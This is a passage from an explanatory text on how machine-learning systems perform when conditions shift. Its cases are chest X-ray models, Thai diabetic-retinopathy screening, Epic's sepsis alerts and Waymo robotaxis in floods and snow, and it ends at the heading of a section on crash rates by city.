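To check that disease rates were responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

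| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As the rates moved apart, its score rose at the training hospitals and seemed to fall in Indiana. The fall is less certain than the rise, because the Indiana scores are uncertain by about 0.09 either way. But the growing gap between the two scores is hard to explain without the shortcut.

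A model trained and tested at one hospital can still learn to predict disease from where an X-ray was taken. Within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish inpatient X-rays from emergency ones, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient group and 32.8% in the emergency group. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with the colours inverted.

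External validation can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that learns to detect the tubes may score well at any hospital whose archive contains treated patients, then fail on new emergency patients who do not have a tube yet. The records therefore have to come from the same stage of care in which the model will be used, as well as the same place.

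More recent imaging trials have tried to deal with local differences before a model affects anyone's care. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes running a mammography model at 12 screening sites in London without letting it influence decisions. The researchers monitored distribution shift and changes in the share of women the model would recall, and adjusted its decision threshold for local services. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*, reports that in two clinic studies Google's models found more cancers than the first human reader, with statistically equivalent specificity. One of these studies had only three months of follow-up, so cancers that surfaced later would not have counted as misses for either the model or the reader. The results are encouraging about transfer, but they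 apply to a model whose threshold can be adjusted for each site. A hospital that installs it with a fixed threshold would be using a slightly different system.

### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photographs away, and results could take ten weeks. Google had developed a model that could grade a photograph in minutes.

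The evidence for using the model in Thailand was good by the usual standards. An earlier test used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, so the patients clearly came from the right population. But all the images were gradable, meaning clear enough for a reader to judge.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited 11 clinics over eight months to watch nurses use the system and interview them. The developers had designed the model to reject any photograph below a quality threshold, because a blurred or dark image can hide signs of disease. In the clinics, nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

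Poor photographs were therefore an unseen condition. Suppose a model wrongly refers 5% of healthy patients when their photographs are good, and a fifth of all photographs are unusable. If every unusable photograph also leads to a referral, 24% of healthy patients are sent to a specialist (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05). The published error rate of 5% would still be correct, but only for patients whose photographs were usable.

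Rejecting a bad image is safer than guessing, but patients whose images were rejected had to travel to another clinic on another day, and nurses spent time retaking pictures they believed showed a healthy eye. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload over slow internet connections, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said her clinic had managed only ten patients in the first two hours.

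The team changed the procedure rather than the model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began reviewing ungradable images alongside patients' medical records, so a rejected photograph no longer meant an automatic referral. The team also began holding design workshops with nurses, potential camera operators and retinal specialists at future sites.

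*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a parallel study, measured accuracy in the same programme. It followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, and its specificity was 95.4%. The accuracy therefore carried over to the clinics, but the earlier data could not show how often the model would be able to give an answer, or what would happen to the patient when it couldn't.

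Camera skills matter in richer countries too. MDedge reported on an American comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics employed a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. Google has since expanded its eye screening through partner organisations, and Google Research says patients now receive a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. That is the speed in good conditions, and a developer moving the system to a new clinic would still want to know what share of images there are unusable.

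Badly described symptoms are a problem for general-purpose chatbots, as badly lit photographs are for image-based models. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* covers an experiment in which chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy when researchers gave them complete written cases, but with less than 35% accuracy when volunteers described the same sort of problem in their own words. The chatbots are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how today's models would perform. The comparison is still worth repeating, because complete written cases include information that a worried patient may leave out.

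### The original Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of American hospitals and health systems, sells a model that warns of sepsis. The original version was based on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

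In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction tool, covering 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre. They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model flagged 843 of them and missed the other 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, and only 12% of those alerts were correct, so doctors would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that doctors would have needed 109 assessments per case if they had reassessed patients at every high score, looking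 for sepsis within the next four hours. Neither account gives a figure from Epic for sensitivity or alert burden.

Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, which produces more false alarms in any such model. But the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases even at that threshold, and would have missed more at a higher one. An alert was also weak evidence of sepsis, since 12.1% of patients with an alert had it, compared with about 6.6% of all hospitalised patients.

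Much of the gap between the model's results at Epic's three health systems and at Michigan seems to have arisen because the two sides measured different things, rather than because the model worked less well at Michigan. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Michigan used criteria closer to those of US public health agencies and excluded scores where the alert came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical use.

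Clinicians' decisions can also leak into a model's inputs. The original model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already believed. This resembles the chest-tube shortcut. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite two other evaluations consistent with this. One used a definition based on diagnostic codes and obtained an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's own range. The other obtained an AUC of 0.62, which fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

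How much an alarm helps depends on how quickly doctors act without it. At Michigan, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all cases. A hospital with slower treatment might have gained more from the same model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found even less benefit in two county emergency departments, where the model caught 14.7% of cases and its median warning time was zero minutes.

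The original model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions at once, according to a comparison across networked hospitals described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and its developers trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still had the original.

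Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned Epic's revised sepsis model to its own data. The revised model beat the original at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Its results were in line with or above Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each one so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

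| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among patients analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The threshold row contains the most practical finding. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. A score of 30 doesn't mean the same thing in the two places, even after local tuning.

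The last row, like the ungradable photographs, concerns cases the system could not assess. During a patient's first hour, the revised model gives no reliable score until a blood count comes back, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those patients are counted as missed, the 60% falls to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Part of the difference between the two hospitals comes from how quickly their laboratories return results, and changing the model's weights would not remove that part.

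Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients arrive than sepsis that develops during their stay. Emory and MetroHealth had more of the former. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar pattern within one health system in Massachusetts, where the AUC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care is very ill, so the model has less to distinguish patients by. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports that at another hospital, 95.1% of the clinical variables examined were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% in intensive care. Significance also depends on how many patients each department has, so the contrast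 probably exaggerates the medical difference.

Dutta and colleagues also scored one set of predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. They ran the model on 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians its scores, so the alerts could not influence who received the tests and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under a public health surveillance definition. A hospital comparing its own result with a published one could therefore see a drop or gain of 0.09 solely because the two used different definitions.

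It is unclear how much local tuning contributes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the revised model without tuning at three Boston-area hospitals and obtained an AUC of 0.86, within the range of the tuned sites. None of these studies compared the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, which would settle the question.

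Tuttle and colleagues raise a more basic objection to all these scores. The usual method takes one score per patient. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest of the whole stay. Ward staff can't know in advance which eight hours to look at. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home quickly, which gives the model fewer chances to raise a false alarm about them. When the researchers judged every prediction on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues used a similar method with a 12-hour horizon and found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the details. Even so, a per-patient AUC of 0.86 is a weak basis for predicting how staff will experience the alarm.

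### Positive predictive value and prevalence

The share of alerts that are right is the positive predictive value. It depends on the model's sensitivity, meaning the share of sick patients it flags, its specificity, meaning the share of healthy patients it leaves alone, and the prevalence of the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

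At the threshold Tuttle and colleagues used, the revised sepsis model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Suppose those figures stay fixed while the model moves between hospitals with different sepsis rates. For every 10,000 patients:

| Prevalence | Patients with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 620 | 1,116 | 35.7% |
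| 3.3% | 330 | 205 | 1,199 | 14.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 62 | 1,228 | 4.8% |

The middle row is the real case, for which Tuttle and colleagues measured 14.5%. At 1% prevalence, staff would answer about 20 false alerts for each true one, although the model treats any given patient exactly as before. The ratio worsens because fewer patients have sepsis, while the number of false alerts hardly changes.

In the X-ray study, with the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the NIH model had a specificity of 24.7% at NIH and 21.2% at Mount Sinai. Its positive predictive value was 1.5% at NIH and 40.1% at Mount Sinai. The model's AUC was lower at Mount Sinai, so judging it by positive predictive value alone would have wrongly suggested a large improvement.

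A hospital that knows its own prevalence can put it into the formula, as in the two-city reweighting example, but this is safe only under pure prevalence shift, when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That assumption fails across the age groups in Tuttle and colleagues' data. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of patients under 34 and 7.0% of those over 69. With the overall sensitivity and specificity, the formula predicts positive predictive values of about 3% and 27%, but the measured values were 22.9% and 13.7%, which reverses the order. Specificity was 99.2% among the younger patients but only 67.8% among the older ones, who have many other reasons for abnormal results. A hospital with an older population would therefore have a higher rate of sepsis and less reliable alerts.

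### Local validation and the small hospital

These results make a strong case for testing a model at each hospital before anyone acts on its output. Michigan's experience with the original model shows what can happen without such a test, and the revised model's results show that even a good model needs its thresholds set locally. A hospital can test a model without disturbing care by running it silently for some months, as the Massachusetts and Boston-area teams did, then labeling the outcomes and counting how many alerts each threshold would have produced. Wong and colleagues recommend local validation for every hospital that adopts the revised model, and note that health systems commonly install such tools without it.

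Small hospitals lack the data to retrain a model, and often the staff to analyse it. The Massachusetts health system used about 250,000 encounters to train its local version. Its two critical access hospitals, which are small hospitals serving mainly rural areas, had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months, so they would need about ten years to gather as many.

Checking a model takes much less data. The precision of the check depends mainly on the number of sick patients, and the two small hospitals had 102 sepsis cases in that period, or about 50 each. With 50 cases, a measured AUC of 0.63 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.70, by a standard approximation. That interval excludes the AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported for its original model. Half a year of records from one small hospital could therefore have revealed the discrepancy, though not its cause.

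Fifty cases are too few for finer decisions. If the model caught 30 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, so choosing a threshold would be largely guesswork. The estimate would be even less certain for a rarer disease, and the hospital would learn almost nothing about subgroups such as cancer patients.

A small hospital can estimate a model's performance from a larger hospital's results if it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both. Across the whole Massachusetts system, a threshold of 9 caught 82.4% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 19.3% of other patients, and 11.4% of alerts were right. The critical access hospitals had a sepsis rate of 0.9%, against 2.9% overall, so under that assumption only about 4% of their alerts would be right. The hospital can then use its own 50 cases to look for signs that the borrowed figures are badly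 wrong, which is more realistic than estimating everything from scratch. The results by age group suggest that these figures may be wrong, and I would trust figures from similar small hospitals more than the average of a system dominated by teaching hospitals.

### What the FDA expects

In 2021 the Michigan researchers attributed the spread of Epic's original model partly to loose federal regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out more detailed expectations in its 2022 guidance on decision-support software. The guidance lists a program that detects sepsis and alerts clinicians as an example of a medical device, which means the agency has authority over such programs.

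In January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general, the FDA recommends that developers test on data that represent the intended patients and are independent of the training data, for example because they come from different clinical sites. It also recommends that developers report how performance varies between subgroups. If a developer relies on monitoring after launch to control a risk, the FDA wants the application to include the monitoring plan.

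Local tuning complicates this kind of review because the hospital ends up running a slightly different version from the one the FDA assessed. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans, in which developers describe planned modifications and the tests each must pass. A plan can include modifications that differ from site to site. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect when it deteriorates.

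These documents are recommendations to developers. A developer can follow them by testing at several varied sites without producing any evidence about the next hospital that buys the product. That hospital is still largely responsible for checking the threshold, the alert burden and the share of its patients the model cannot score.

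## Robotaxis on flooded and snowy roads

A hospital can check a sepsis model by running it silently for a few months, because patients with sepsis keep arriving. Floods are less regular, so a robotaxi company may operate in a city for years before one of its cars encounters deep water, and by then the car has no human driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, ran driverless taxis in 11 American cities in spring 2026, according to Government Technology. Floods interrupted its service in several of them that year.

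### The San Antonio recall

Waymo began limited service in San Antonio in February 2026. On 20 April the city's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain (radio station WMMO, 2026). An empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road, and the water swept it into Salado Creek. Recovering the car took days (KSAT, *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles*, 2026).

The most exact account is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The road had a 40 mph speed limit, and Waymo wrote that its car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo described the general defect as well, writing that on higher-speed roads its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable.

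Four days after the incident, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of the driving system. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo owns the whole fleet and had already applied an interim remedy to every vehicle on 20 April, so nobody had to take a car to a garage.

Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. It did not change how the car responded to water. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the final remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report describing it. Later that month Waymo was still working on software updates for flooded roads, according to Claims Journal (2026).

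Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that another empty Waymo had become stranded in San Antonio floodwater earlier in April. Cars with passengers had also got stuck in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September that led Waymo to pause service there for three days. Waymo's record therefore already included rare encounters with deep water, including some that had left cars stuck.

### Atlanta, a month later

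Soon after the new weather limits took effect, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). Waymo said the streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert, one of the signals the company uses to decide when to restrict its cars.

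One passenger that afternoon was Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first tried to pull over for safety but turned into a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and was stuck for several minutes before getting out by itself. It then reached a bridge with water beneath it. Other cars were getting through on the left, but the Waymo took the deeper right-hand lane and got stuck again.

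Waymo said that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that a handful of others had been "temporarily waylaid". It suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston while service in San Antonio was still paused. It resumed service in Atlanta the following week.

Not all of these incidents should count against the interim remedy, which concerned higher-speed roads. Some of Knudsen's trouble was on ordinary streets and in a car park. But the storm did show that a limit based on a forecast gives no protection on any road that floods before the forecast is issued.

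### Perception, depth or the decision to stop

A car can end up in deep water because it failed to detect the water, misjudged the depth, or drove on despite adequate information. Each fault needs a different repair. More images of flooded streets would help with detection but would not fix a planner that fails to respond to a correct warning.

According to Waymo, the system in San Antonio detected the water and classed it as "potentially" impassable. That word suggests the depth was still uncertain, which would be understandable because cameras and laser sensors mostly register the surface of muddy water, not the road beneath it. A system could estimate depth by comparing the height of the surface with the height of the road on a stored map, but Waymo didn't explain in the recall form how its cars do it. It also left the field for the cause of the defect blank.

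The decision rule seems to be at least partly at fault, since the system had a warning and the car kept going. The defect also affected two generations of the driving system, which a fault in their shared software would explain more simply than a problem with one set of sensors.

The trouble may have arisen on faster roads because stopping there is more dangerous, as other vehicles may hit a stationary car from behind. Suppose p is the probability that the water is impassable, L is the harm from driving into impassable water, and S is the expected harm from stopping. The expected harm from driving on is p × L, so the car should stop whenever p is greater than S/L. If L is a thousand times S, the car should stop at any probability above 0.1%. If the risk of being hit from behind made S 50 times as large, the threshold would rise to 5%, and a car that estimated a 3% chance of impassable water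 would carry on. Waymo has not said that its planner works like this, but any planner has to weigh the two dangers somehow.

Slowing down is a compromise that is right for a shallow puddle, where the main danger is losing grip, but it does not stop the car from entering deep moving water.

The Atlanta incidents seem to have had other causes. If Knudsen was right that the car entered the second flood at normal speed, then it had either failed to detect the water or classified it as harmless. The choice of lane under the bridge looks like an error in estimating the water's depth. A better stopping rule for San Antonio would not necessarily have prevented either incident.

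Changing the rule alone also exchanges one kind of error for another. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 patches of standing water in a year and 20 are too deep to cross:

| Rule | Deep patches entered | Unnecessary stops |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down but never stop | 20 | 0 |
| Stop at all standing water | 0 | 980 |
| Stop if the estimated depth is too great; the estimate is right for 90% of deep and 90% of shallow patches | 2 | 98 |
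| The same rule with an estimate that is right for 99% of deep and 98% of shallow patches | 0.2 | about 20 |

In the third row, 98 of the 116 stops are unnecessary because dangerous cases are rare, which is also why most sepsis alerts are false. Only a better depth estimate reduces the numbers in both columns at once.

### How little a large mileage total contains

By October 2025 Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles without a human driver. If a car met an impassable flood once every 10 million miles, that record would include about ten such encounters. Even if the cars had handled all ten correctly, a system that fails at a quarter of impassable floods would still get through ten without a failure about 6% of the time. Another 100 million miles of similar driving would add only about ten more encounters.

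The overall failure rate would not reveal the problem either. A car that drove into all ten floods would add one failure per 10 million miles, which would be easy to overlook among everyday collisions. An average over all miles mostly reflects performance on dry roads, where most of the miles are driven.

Waymo's caution further limits the record. On Christmas Day 2025 it paused service in San Francisco because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. The pause was sensible, but it left the company's San Francisco record without the hours when flooding was most likely. The record therefore understates how often floods occur in the city, and the tighter limits since April will widen that gap.

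Evidence of failure in one city applies to other cities more readily than evidence of success. One car that slowed but kept driving on a flooded road in San Antonio justified a recall everywhere, because the other cars ran software with the same defect. Ten thousand trips on dry roads in Phoenix could not have shown that the software was free of that defect.

### San Francisco in November

At about 10:20 on the morning of 18 November 2026, water was spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street in San Francisco and had flooded two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a bystander who complained that the car was standing in the shallowest of the flooded lanes. San Francisco is among the cities Waymo knows best, so unfamiliar streets are unlikely to explain what happened.

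Across the city, a passenger with about 500 earlier rides reported that his car had pulled over more than ten times in 90 minutes. Another Waymo was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents. Waymo said it had tracked the storm beforehand and reduced the number of cars on the road. It paused the whole service around 11 a.m., after cars had begun to stall.

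The error on Oak Street was the reverse of the one in San Antonio. The car stopped, which was much safer for anyone inside than driving into a creek but caused problems for other road users. The stalls are weak evidence of whether Waymo's software remedy had fixed the stopping rule by then, because the recall concerned higher-speed roads and the cars may have always stopped for water on slower streets.

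These cases are better evidence about the limits of a long local record. The same streets can become a new environment when the weather changes, although people usually worry about distribution shift when a system moves to a new city. San Francisco's record is a much better guide to how a car behaves at Oak and Cole on an ordinary morning than to how it behaves there when water is coming out of the ground.

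The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, which may not hold for these stalls because one storm can affect the whole fleet at once. The passenger whose car pulled over ten times could no longer reach Waymo's support line and suspected that too many others were calling. If a stuck car needs remote help, its chance of getting free depends on how many other cars are stuck. A company that reliably resolves single stalls could therefore still fail when fifty happen together.

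Something similar happened in December 2025, when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the resulting gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. A storm or blackout affects many cars at once, so as evidence about the whole fleet it is closer to one trial than to thousands.

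Human drivers also had trouble in the November flood, when firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded near Alemany and Bayshore Boulevards. A fair comparison would require knowing how many robotaxis and how many human-driven cars encountered deep water, and reports of individual incidents don't provide those numbers.

Waymo paused service throughout the Bay Area from 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecast storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials were also asking residents to avoid nonessential travel. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) described the pause as indefinite.

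### Preparing for snow

Companies have more time to prepare for snow than for floods, because snow returns each winter to predictable places where engineers can go to find it. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) describes how the company planned to extend its service to colder cities.

Waymo first divides winter into different conditions. Snowfall can range from a light dusting to a whiteout, the road may be icy, slushy, well ploughed or marked by tyre tracks, and snow may be piled along the roadside. The software has to tell snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface apart, and the car drives more slowly and accelerates and brakes more gently when it detects less grip. Heating elements and automatic cleaning keep the sensors clear.

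Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra mountains. On closed courses, engineers can make the car lose traction on ice without endangering anyone. They use simulation to test situations they cannot easily arrange, such as the snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025, which Waymo calls a once-in-100-year event. After validation, Waymo sets guidelines for when its cars may operate, based on local conditions.

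This is a much better plan than waiting to encounter snow in ordinary driving. Dividing winter into types makes gaps visible, and closed courses supply many trials of a rare hazard at low cost. Waymo's claims about wet weather were less detailed. In the same post, it stated that its system "successfully navigates rain, fog, sandstorms, and freezing temperatures", a list that omits standing water. If Waymo had classified wet roads the way it classifies snowy ones, it would have separated falling rain from water on the ground.

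If "tens of thousands" means 50,000 miles, that is about 0.05% of the driverless total. If no serious failure occurred in those miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one failure per 17,000 miles. Divided equally among the six winter conditions that Waymo illustrates, the same miles would give a bound of one per 2,800 miles for each condition. That is far too weak to support driverless service without the closed-course tests and simulations, which depend on their own assumptions. For example, a simulator that overstates tyre grip on slush will make the car look safer than it is, however many miles are simulated.

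Waymo says its miles in snow let the system learn from real driving, so those miles can't serve as independent evidence of how well the system drives. Country roads in upstate New York may also differ from a Denver street where cars have packed the snow into ice.

Waymo named Denver, Detroit and Washington as snowy cities where it was expanding operations and still validating the system. Its post describes a sound way to gather evidence but does not provide that evidence, because it includes no count of failures or human takeovers. Convincing evidence would cover a full winter in one of those cities, including the miles driven in each type of snow and the hours when Waymo kept its cars parked.

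### One system for every city

Waymo bases its case for expansion on building a single driver: "the same Waymo Driver navigating foggy San Francisco can navigate snowy Denver". Many driving tasks, such as predicting whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, are the same everywhere. Cameras, radar and laser sensors fail under different conditions, so together they can cope with weather in which one of them would fail. The software also receives information about current road conditions and can adapt to them without a separate model for each place.

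A shared system also has safety advantages. After the San Antonio flood, cars in every city received the new restrictions on the same day, whereas a human driver in Atlanta does not learn from another driver's accident in Texas.

Claims Journal cited the floods as a sign of how hard it is for driverless cars to adapt to unexpected conditions without human judgement. Semafor grouped the floods with the San Francisco blackout and an incident in China in which at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped in traffic, and suggested that such unpredictability could slow the spread of robotaxis around the world.

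The critics' argument is stronger if it is about many rare conditions combined. Suppose there are a hundred kinds of unusual situation, and a car meets each about once in a million miles. Together they occur about once in 10,000 miles. Fixing how the car handles floods removes one of the hundred. If a new city brings a different set, the next unusual situation will probably be one that nobody has fixed the car to handle.

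This argument also has a weakness, because an unexpected situation does not always lead to serious harm. The reported flood incidents mostly involved empty cars, delays and blocked lanes. A system that stops somewhere safe whenever it encounters something unfamiliar could generalise well enough without recognising every situation. However, when the car in Atlanta attempted this, it selected a flooded car park as the place to stop.

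The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. Waymo mainly claims that one system can learn to drive in both fog and snow, which may well be true. That would not show that a good record in fog supports a numerical claim about ice. Waymo's engineers seem to accept this, since their snow programme sought out snow instead of relying on the miles from California.

### Narrowing the operating conditions

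Narrowing the operational design domain reduces how many floods the car encounters, whereas a software repair reduces how often it fails in one. Narrowing is a good first response because it can take effect within hours, before engineers know why the car failed. It is most useful when the danger is visible well in advance, as it was before the November pause.

The protection depends on how reliably the limit keeps cars out of floods. In the earlier two-city example, floods could add up to 10⁻³ to the car's failure rate in city B. If weather controls keep the cars away from 90% of those floods, that maximum falls to 10⁻⁴. Lowering it to 10⁻⁵ would require keeping them away from 99%. By the rule of three, showing that the controls miss no more than 1% of floods would take about 300 floods without a miss, which is more than a company is likely to encounter in one city in many years.

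The floods that get past the controls are also a biased sample. They tend to be sudden, like Atlanta's, with passengers already on board and traffic too heavy for the car to retreat easily. The car may do worse in those floods than in floods generally.

Weather forecasts are also too coarse to show conditions on individual streets. Waymo (2022) noted that weather stations are typically at airports, and that conditions can differ between San Francisco's airport and its Sunset district. One station in the region is on a mountain at 3,553 feet, above most of the clouds. To get local readings, Waymo used its cars as mobile weather stations and combined their data into a map. This helps with fog and rain, but if a car has already driven into deep water, its reading comes too late to protect it, though it may protect later cars.

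Weather forecasts cannot predict some floods, such as those from a burst water main. The Atlanta newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to one, and Waymo did not answer. The car would have to recognise by itself that it had left its permitted conditions, using the same detection and judgement of depth that failed before the restriction. Narrowing the domain therefore reduces how often the car relies on these abilities but does not remove the need for them.

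The restriction can also be too broad. Waymo's new limits in April applied to particular times and fast roads, but in November it paused service across a whole region. A broad pause is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on predicting which streets will flood, but it leaves people without the service, perhaps when they would most like to avoid driving. It also produces no new evidence about how the cars handle water.

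Waymo's response was more complete in a separate recall, over cars entering freeway construction zones. It stopped using freeways, updated the software to recognise the zones better and slow down near them, and began to return on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November, California temporarily banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after incidents that included three of them entering an active construction zone. ABC News gives no date for the construction-zone incident. If it happened after the update, the remedy was incomplete and Waymo had lifted its restriction too early.

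To reopen in heavier rain, Waymo would need evidence from outside its ordinary service. It could test cars in water of known depth on a closed course, as it tests them on ice, and count the deep patches they enter and the shallow ones they avoid. It could also run its weather rules on years of archived forecasts and flood reports to see how many floods the rules would have missed. A company could run this second test for a new city before sending any cars there.

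## Predicting a robotaxi's crash rate in a new city

Ordinary crashes, unlike failures in impassable floods, happen often enough for a fleet's record to give a rate. Waymo's cars have had hundreds in several cities. An insurer has to price coverage for robotaxis in Miami before it has any claims from there, so it has reason to ask what crashes in other cities imply about Miami. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) proposes a statistical method for this and applies it to Waymo.

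### Crash rates in four cities

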